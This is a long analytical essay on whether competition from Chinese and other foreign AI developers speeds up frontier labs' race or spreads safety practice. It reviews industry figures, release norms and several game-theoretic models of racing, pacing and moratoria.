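# Competition between AI developers in different countries: does it speed up the race or spread safety practice?

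## The developers, the two claims and what would count as evidence

General-purpose AI models are trained on huge amounts of text, images and other data, and can do many kinds of work, from answering questions to writing software. Until late 2024, a handful of American companies made nearly all of the most capable ones, known as frontier models. Since then, developers in China have released models close to the best American ones, and weaker competitors have emerged in France, the Gulf and South Korea.

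People who study AI disagree about what this competition does to safety. One view is that a close foreign rival pushes the leading American companies to build and release faster, with less care. The other is that foreign developers, many of whom publish their methods and let anyone download their models, spread safety practice around the world along with cheaper techniques. Safety practice here means what a developer does to find and reduce dangers: testing, safeguards, published reports, and sometimes delaying or withholding a release.

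### The developers

The leading labs, the companies that build frontier models, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) are sometimes included. Their scarcest resource is computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates each lab's supply at the end of 2025 in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates have wide margins of error, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

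Most of the labs' best models are closed, meaning that customers pay to use them over the internet and the model stays on the company's servers. The exceptions are usually smaller models, such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

China's main developers are fast followers, which reproduce frontier capabilities within months and usually at lower cost. Moonshot, a Beijing startup, is a good example. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) sets that estimate beside Moonshot's release of a rival to the American models ten weeks later. That model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world on one index of general ability in July, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).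 By September newer models, most of them American, had pushed it down to ninth. (The index does not measure the cyber skills Amodei was talking about, so the two facts don't contradict each other.)

These companies have far fewer resources than their American rivals. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) projects that Chinese spending on AI infrastructure will reach $139 billion in 2026, against about $800 billion in the United States. US export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China, constrain them further. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, raised $7.4 billion in 2026, which The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China's bid to flood the world with cheap AI* (2026) describes as the largest private AI financing in Chinese history. Yet Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*, quotes Liang as saying DeepSeek cannot afford to train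 the largest models.

Revenue is just as lopsided. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) estimates annual recurring revenue (recent monthly revenue scaled up to a year) at $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and single-digit billions for each Chinese developer.

| Developer | Country | Background | Annual recurring revenue, 2026 | Open weights? |
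|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | E-commerce and cloud group; Qwen models | $2.4bn | Mostly |
| ByteDance | China | Owner of TikTok; Doubao chatbot | $4bn | Main models closed |
| Tencent | China | Owner of WeChat; Hunyuan models | No separate figure | Some |
| DeepSeek | China | Startup from the hedge fund High-Flyer | $0.5bn | Yes |
| Moonshot | China | Startup with Alibaba and Tencent as investors; Kimi models | $1bn | Yes, with conditions for large hosts |
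| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | Spin-out of Tsinghua University; GLM models | $1.8bn | Yes |
| Mistral | France | Startup | $1bn expected by year's end | Yes |
| LG AI Research | South Korea | Research arm of LG; EXAONE models | No separate figure | Yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | State research institute; Falcon models | No separate figure | Yes |

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, which are the learned numbers that determine its output. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese open models, gives several reasons for releasing weights: researchers gain standing abroad, companies hope to steer users towards paid services, and the Chinese government approves. Releasing weights is an expensive way to compete, because other companies can sell access to the same model. Z.ai opened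 the weights of one model in August 2026. Within three weeks, 26 other companies were selling access to it on the same marketplace, and Z.ai's share of the traffic had fallen from 88% to 22% (Zhang Yaqi, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, 2026).

Mistral is the strongest follower outside China and the United States. ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* (2026) reported that the company raised the money in September 2026 at a valuation of €21 billion, in a round that Samsung helped to lead. The Korean and Gulf developers are further back. In a ranking of open-weight models that Meinhardt and colleagues recorded in December 2025, the top 25 included 23 Chinese models, one from Mistral and one from OpenAI. The ranking is based on users' votes and developers can game it, but the gap is large.

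### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes six stages in developing a model. Developers first gather and clean the data. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, the model learns general patterns. Post-training then shapes its behaviour by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then build the model into a product, release it, and monitor how people use it.

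Developers can do safety work at any of these stages. They can filter dangerous knowledge out of the data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and add a separate filter that blocks harmful inputs and outputs. Before release, they can run capability evaluations, which test whether the model could do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models could give such help. Monitoring after release can catch what the tests missed. This matters more as models act on their own because, according to a companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, tests before release are a poor guide to how AI agents behave in use.

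Testing before release is probably the easiest part to cut. It takes time when the product is otherwise ready, and customers don't see it.

Many companies have published a safety framework, a set of rules saying which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, so a company can usually rewrite rules it finds inconvenient.

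Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the model. Users can remove its safeguards more easily than with a closed model, and they can run it where the developer can't see what they are doing. The developer therefore has to do most of its safety work before publication.

### The race claim

The claim that foreign rivals make the leading labs less careful (the race claim, for short) is a chain of cause and effect, and each link would leave traces:

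1. A foreign developer comes close enough to the frontier to threaten a leading lab's customers, investors or political support. Test scores, prices and revenue would show this.
2. The lab's managers notice and expect to lose something. Internal messages and public statements would show this.
3. They shorten testing, bring a release forward or weaken the safety framework. The evidence would lie in release dates, test reports and successive versions of the rules.
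4. The model reaches the public with dangers that slower work would have found or reduced. Independent tests and records of incidents bear on this.

Cheap rivals may have taken business that OpenAI and Anthropic would otherwise have won, but they did not stop the two companies from growing. The Straits Times reports that a standard task costs 2 cents on DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $2.75 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that one San Francisco startup cut its bill by about 90% when it switched to DeepSeek. Yet Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year by August.

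The race claim also has a political version, in which governments loosen the rules for AI labs. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Officials who believe that will see any rule that slows an American lab as helping China. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, replies that some of this view's most vocal supporters, including Sacks, also pushed to loosen limits on chip sales abroad, which is odd if they think months are decisive. This is a fair point about their motives, but it weakens the race claim less, because a lab or a government can speed up in response to a threat that its leaders have exaggerated.

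### The spread claim

The claim that foreign competition spreads safety practice has its own chain:

1. A developer or research group makes a safety method, a test tool or a norm available, through papers, open code, open weights or shared standards.
2. A developer that lacked it takes it up, and does so sooner or more fully because of the competition.
3. That developer applies it to the models it actually releases.
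4. Those models are safer than they would otherwise have been.

Ideas do spread between competitors. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, notes in *Two Loops* (2026) that most of China's frontier labs have published details of their models. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, gives the example of DeepSeek's "sparse attention", which reduces the computation and memory a model needs. Z.ai and other Chinese labs later adopted it. Release norms spread too. Baidu, the Chinese search company, championed closed models until its open rivals succeeded, and it made the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models public in June 2025.

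Neither of those is a safety practice, though. A method that makes models cheaper can spread quickly because every developer profits from it, but developers have no such incentive to adopt a test that might delay a release. Distillation, for example, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can pass on much of that model's skill without passing on the tests its developer ran.

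There are some signs that Chinese developers are doing more on safety itself. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Moonshot's technical report on its Kimi K2 model included a section on safety evaluations, and that DeepSeek followed its R1 model with a peer-reviewed paper that included a 12-page safety report. The DeepSeek paper came out well after the model's weights, so it is better evidence that the company was willing to disclose safety work than that it ran tests that could have delayed the release. The paper also doesn't show whether competition played a part, since safety methods might have reached China through journals and conferences anyway.

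### Why both claims can be true

The race claim is about how quickly and carefully the leading labs work, while the spread claim is about how many other developers have safety methods and use them. Either outcome can change without the other.

Suppose an American lab cuts its testing from eight weeks to four because of a Chinese release, and in the same year three Chinese developers begin testing for biological risks with tools that American researchers published. Both claims are then true, and whether the world is safer depends on how much harm each model could do. A careless release at the frontier is the first to expose people to a new danger. Careless work by a follower matters some months later, when its models have the same abilities and perhaps open weights. Both claims could also be false, if labs ignore their foreign rivals and followers copy only what saves money.

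Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the United States should compete hard with China and also consider common safety protocols with it. This position only makes sense if speeding up the race and spreading safety practice are separable.

### What makes the evidence hard to read

Nobody can observe a world in which DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot never became close competitors. The natural substitute is to compare what a lab did before and after a surprising foreign release, but other things change at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, progress has come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power while they answer. Developers can make these improvements without repeating a months-long pre-training run, so releases could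 well have sped up after January 2025 even if R1 had never existed.

American labs also compete with one another, and by most commercial measures that race is closer than their race with Chinese labs. Epoch AI found Anthropic's revenue growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold, and projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around the middle of 2026. Spending reflects the same competition. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026). China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so an American lab is probably more likely to lose customers to another American lab than to a Chinese one.

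So a shorter test period at OpenAI is not evidence for the race claim until someone has ruled out Anthropic and Google as the cause. The best evidence would be a change that follows a foreign release when no American rival had recently released a model, or a document from the time that names the foreign developer as the reason. Even a stated reason needs some care, because a company that opposes regulation benefits from pointing to China but not from admitting that it was worried about an American competitor.

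Chinese developers also compete with each other. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in Z.ai fell 40% in two days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. If Z.ai now tests less or publishes more, it may be responding to Moonshot rather than to foreign developers.

### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. |
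| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3. |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step. |
| 29 April 2025 | Alibaba releases Qwen3. |
| June 2025 | Baidu opens the weights of Ernie 4.5. |
| July 2025 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2 and Z.ai releases GLM-4.5. |
| September 2025 | Qwen passes Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models. |
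| April 2026 | DeepSeek previews V4. |
| June 2026 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2. |
| July 2026 | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 and publishes its weights on 27 July. |
| 8 September 2026 | The FBI and two other US agencies accuse Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation. Beijing rejects the charge. |
| September 2026 | Mistral raises €3 billion, the largest equity round by a European technology company. |

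## Formal models: what a stronger rival does to speed and caution

Game theorists study races between developers with simple mathematical models that specify what each developer wants, knows and can do. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. They can then make a rival stronger, hold everything else fixed, and work out what happens to speed and caution. They can use the results to identify what would have to be true for a stronger rival to make a careful company careless, but they need records and experiments to learn how real companies behave.

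### A race with one winner

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which sums up its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

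A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can still overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff is then about s − Δ, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. So it overtakes when

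s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader loses the race if its safety is above Δ/e and takes extra risk for no gain if it is below. Its safety is therefore Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, which matches the paper's formula.

When enmity (e) is 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster. If the rival halves the lead to 0.3, the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Lower enmity can make up for a smaller lead, since at e = 0.5 a lead of 0.3 again gives a 40% chance of disaster.

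These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and one unit of capability is the amount a team must give up to be completely safe. A six-month lead is therefore 0.5 units if complete safety would take a year of extra work, but more than enough if it would take a month. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so the American lead of six to nine months that David Sacks described could be dangerously small or quite comfortable.

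The formula also depends only on the gap between the leader and the team in second place. If OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to each other than to any Chinese developer, a Chinese developer's move from fifth place to third does not affect the result. The claim that foreign competition speeds up the race therefore needs another assumption, most likely that enmity differs between pairs of rivals. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the reasoning still works if it varies. Each rival then sets its own limit on the leader's safety, and the leader has to keep to the lowest. An American rival 0.2 behind, with an enmity of 0.4, would limit the leader's safety level to 0.5. A Chinese rival twice as far behind, with an enmity of 1, would limit it to 0.4. The relevant enmity is the follower's towards the leader, because it determines whether the follower would gamble to overtake.

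### More competitors

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when capabilities fall at random between 0 and some maximum, μ. A high μ means that differences in capability matter more than savings on safety. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
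| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add risk, because a bigger field makes a close second more likely. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so powerful AI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. They also find that firms expect to gain from reaching the goal when there are few of them, but above a critical number they expect to lose by it and race anyway. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that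 a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Two of their findings complicate the usual argument about foreign rivals. First, a firm that can credibly commit to a slower, safer path leads its competitors to slow down too, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that adds more safety than its lead allows loses. Second, giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI closer, but it lowers the risk when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. So it isn't obvious that using export controls to limit a follower's chips makes the race safer.

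The assumption of a fixed pool of resources fits foreign competition least well. A Chinese developer brings its own money and engineers rather than taking them from an American lab. That could mean more speed and more safety work in total, or just more speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats underinvestment in safety under competition as a familiar result and tries to measure its size.

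In evolutionary models, firms copy whatever seems to be working for others, rather than calculating as the firms above do. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, summarise a series of such models by Han and colleagues, in which firms often ignore safety norms unless policy gives them a reason not to. This can happen without any firm predicting what its rivals will do. If a careless firm gets ahead without an accident, others copy it. By the same logic, a careful firm that prospered would spread caution, so the outcome depends on whether careful firms visibly fall behind because of their safety work.

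### What rivals know about each other

In the table above, the safest case is the one in which teams know nothing about capability, because a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would help. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, which are more common than races in which every team is weak. This result would weaken the case for developers publishing more about their models.

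Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the effect of a stronger rival depends on how predictable the race is. They model two states developing a dangerous military technology, with the same capability, safety and enmity as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the state with the higher score doesn't always win. A parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1 in the final score, a state wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues'.

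Low decisiveness makes states more careful, because giving up safety gains them little. It also affects whether openness is safer than secrecy. Learning that a rival is close tempts both sides to cut corners, while learning that it is far away eases that pressure. The second effect is larger when decisiveness is low, so public knowledge is then safer than secrecy. In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9, the first effect becomes larger once decisiveness rises above about m = 6.

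Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when nobody knows which route will work. By that standard, training the next version of a large language model is a fairly decisive race, so publishing exact test scores might do some harm, particularly if they show that the leader and the follower are nearly level.

They illustrate the model with Cold War history. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. In this case, a state that wrongly believed it was behind took more risks. Sputnik is their example of a close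 race in public view. The Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched one of its own within four months.

These cases show that the mechanism is possible, but they are weak evidence that it is common. One case was chosen for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private knowledge. The missile example also measures how many weapons the United States built, not how carefully it built them.

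One extension bears more directly on the United States and China. If one state minds a disaster less than the other, the more cautious state also becomes less safe, because it has to respond to its rival's corner-cutting. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may be the more cautious states when competing with autocracies, but the model does not test this assumption.

### Racing and pacing over time

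In all the models so far, developers choose once. Real developers watch each other for years, so a lab that slows down can see whether its rivals follow and speed up again if they don't. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would pace themselves in this way without a government forcing them.

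Each firm sets its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster strikes at hazard rate λ and permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β.

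Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to wait for it. Once they are level on the threshold, they advance together at speed g. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so the pacing pattern also leads to racing.

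Take two firms that are level and exactly on the threshold, and suppose the hazard above it is constant. If they pace, each firm's profits grow at g(α − β) and carry no risk. With a discount rate of r, this stream of profits is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

times the current annual profit. If they race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms can lose everything at rate λ. That stream is worth

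1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing does at least as well when the first denominator is no larger than the second, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing, so two firms that are level prefer to pace when the yearly hazard is at least that large.

A firm may prefer that both firms pace but still be unwilling to slow down alone. When both slow down, each loses some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's, so its net loss is α − β for each unit of progress. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the full α, so it will slow down alone only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

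With the invented but plausible values α = 0.4 a year, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15, the cutoffs are 5% and 20% a year.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing together, in years of current profit | Value of racing together | Which patterns are stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Both |
| 25% | 10 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

At a 10% hazard, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race. At 2%, each firm does better by racing, even if it trusts the other to slow down.

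A stronger rival takes more of a firm's business, which means a higher β. This reduces the lower cutoff, because more of what each firm gains by racing cancels what the other gains, but the upper cutoff doesn't change. So fiercer competition makes a truce more attractive to both sides without making it safer to go first. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 2% and 8% in the example when g is 0.8.

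Secrecy makes pacing harder. Labs use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly races through a lag of length L builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. When the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, the firms can keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, their formula gives a maximum lag of about eight months at a hazard of 6%, and more than three years at 10%.

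Open-weight releases don't solve this problem, because the lag concerns unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to track what each is building. They write about firms but think the results may also apply to the United States and China, where such access would be much harder to arrange.

The outcomes are worse in their other model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a firm that stops can never restart, so stopping first is a bigger gamble. Even when firms can see each other perfectly, they go at least as far as a monopolist would. If news of a rival's decision to stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm has too little trust that the other is rational, this happens in every equilibrium. Comparing the two models suggests that firms can agree to a pause much more easily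 when they are able to resume work.

### Two countries and a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they took from surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses is less likely to win, but if it does win, there is no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and both countries lose C in a catastrophe. C can be more than 1, so a country can regard catastrophe as much worse than defeat.

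There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What the leading country does | What the trailing country does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the other to pause | Pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races, hoping to overtake |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

Which of these is likely depends on how close the countries are. In the paper's harshest case, the winner takes everything and a small lead counts for a lot. If the countries are level in that case, the paper's formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6 and Trust when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above that, each country pauses whatever the other does.

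A lead of 0.2 is enough for one country to win 88% of the time if both behave alike. With that lead, the leader pauses whatever the follower does once C passes about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. The follower keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Values of C between these two produce Subversion. The follower then wins about 38% of the time, which makes the chance of catastrophe roughly 6%, compared with 15% if both raced. With a lead of 0.5, the follower still races at the same values of C, but it wins only 3% of the time and the risk of catastrophe falls below half a percent.

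In this model, as the follower catches up, the leader becomes less willing to pause alone, but the follower becomes more willing to join a pause because it has more to gain from one that holds. Most arguments about Chinese progress leave out the effect on the follower.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because experts, governments and the public increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call to prohibit superintelligence. Polls and summit declarations show that people put C above zero, but not that any government puts it above 1.6. Governments also give up much less by signing a declaration than by halting development. The model leaves out verification, domestic politics and any option between racing and stopping, such as continuing with more safety work.

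### When a bigger disaster doesn't help

In the last two models, a worse disaster makes restraint more likely. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it can have no effect at all. Two players are each about to deploy a powerful AI worth V to whoever deploys first. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. If it fails, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

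- for the player who deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the player who waits: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them, and deploying is the better choice whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10, D is 100 and V is 20. A player who deploys expects to lose 14 and one who waits expects to lose 20, so deploying is better for each player even though both would be better off if neither did it. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". It gets wider as D grows, because a worse disaster increases the expected loss without changing the decision.

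The algebra is right, but Tan makes a strong assumption. Giving the player who waits the same chance of disaster as the player who deploys assumes that the rival will deploy immediately and be equally safe. If waiting might mean that nobody deploys for another year, the risk of disaster no longer cancels out. Tan replies that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is a given. A RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon describes the choice before the race begins, and in it cooperation is stable when a disaster would do great harm. Whether American and Chinese developers are already in such a race is an empirical question, which neither model can settle because each assumes an answer.

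Tan's treatment of beliefs is perhaps more useful. Suppose a player thinks it would succeed with probability 0.8 and its rival with only 0.7. The harm from a disaster, D, then no longer cancels out of the player's decision and instead favours deploying first. The player believes that doing so cuts the chance of disaster from 0.3 to 0.2, which is worth 10 when D is 100. In the example this offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy an AI of any value. A lab that fears catastrophe and thinks foreign developers are careless has the strongest reason to hurry. That reason weakens if safety practice spreads to those developers and the lab knows it.

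### The assumptions behind the pessimism

Armstrong and colleagues' most alarming numbers come from setting enmity, e, at 1, which makes losing the race as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the harm from a rival's success divided by the harm from a disaster. If a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing, e is 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 is enough for total safety. A company that comes second can still earn billions of dollars a year, so e should be well below 1 for companies. It could be much closer to 1 for a government that expects the loser to be at the winner's mercy. These models therefore support the political version of the race claim better than the commercial one.

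Sharing the prize also lowers enmity. Bova and colleagues add a rule to the same model that requires the winner to give away part of any enormous profits. If it gives half to causes that every firm values as much as its own success, effective enmity halves, and a lead of 0.3 permits a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3.

The prospect of being harmed by a disaster restrains a developer only if its own choices affect the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower overtakes by being less safe, so it has to weigh the higher chance of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that rushes ahead creates a risk that would otherwise be zero. In Tan's model, players can't change the risk by waiting, so the harm doesn't deter them. Much of the public disagreement about slowing down is also about whether restraint would change the risk. People who say that China will build the technology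 anyway are claiming that American restraint would leave the risk unchanged.

A follower that is far behind may give up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team's capability is public, the second team stops being a threat once it trails by e or more. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, similarly find that a weak follower, or one only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier version of that work in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high, so keeping a hostile follower far behind doesn't guarantee caution. The follower also has to know how far behind it is, since weak teams that know only their own capability take more risks.

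Most of these models assume that the race ends when somebody wins and that only the winner's safety matters. Fast followers such as Chinese developers fit this assumption particularly badly, because they keep releasing models after an American lab has reached a capability first. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine this case by counting the loser's safety towards the total risk. Every developer then takes fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution while a rival's carelessness can undo part of the benefit. Even a follower with no chance of winning can therefore make the leader less careful.

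## Formal models: what happens when methods and safety knowledge spread to rivals

In most of the models above, a developer's ability is fixed at the start or comes from its own work. Real developers, especially fast followers, also learn from one another. Capability methods, such as cheaper ways to train a model, help a developer build stronger AI, while safety knowledge helps it build equally strong AI with less danger. In formal models, sharing capability methods can slow a race rather than speed it up, and sharing safety knowledge can make the race more dangerous.

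Some techniques improve both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more reliable. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post about how people respond when something becomes safer, suggests that this may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models.

### Why labs race in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, models three identical labs during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

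Safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year of it cuts the danger of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control by about 64% at every later level of capability. A slower lab therefore reaches each level better prepared, but it also spends longer there. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, V, which is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe).

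Two things make a lab go faster than the industry as a whole would choose:

- **The contest.** One lab wins a prize for commercial leadership, and arriving early improves its odds. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.
- **The shared hazard.** A catastrophe destroys every lab's business, but a lab that speeds up counts only its own loss. With three labs, that is a third of the damage.

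A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The contest's sensitivity to a head start, κ, is 0.075, and the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain, π, is one half. The right-hand side is about 8.3%, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest. Under a common rule that set one research share for all the labs, the delay would be acceptable whenever V ≥ r, or 0.25%, because all the damage is counted and one of the labs gets the prize anyway.

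| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the risk falls to 57%. A speed limit therefore has to bind every lab. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before because it covers safety audits but not speed.

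These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would match that scenario. The model therefore calculates what a common rule would change if labs raced this fast, but doesn't show that they do. The 69-month figure also depends on computing power doubling every six months throughout. Computing power would grow nearly 3,000-fold while labs used almost none of it for capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would still cut the risk to about 4%.

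### What complete publication changes

If every lab publishes its capability findings as soon as it has them, all three work from the same frontier and reach the end of the takeoff together. No lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears.

The problem of the shared hazard disappears too. When findings are private, a lab gets all the time that its research saves but counts only a third of the damage. When the three labs pool their findings, one lab's extra research moves the shared finishing date by only a third as much. It now weighs a third of the benefit against a third of the damage, which is the same trade-off that the whole industry faces. In symbols, the lab stops where

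(1/N) × (rτ − H′) = 0,

where τ is the number of months that a little more research by everyone would save and H′ is the hazard it would add. This gives V = r, exactly as under the common rule. The labs slow to the 69-month pace without any agreement to do so.

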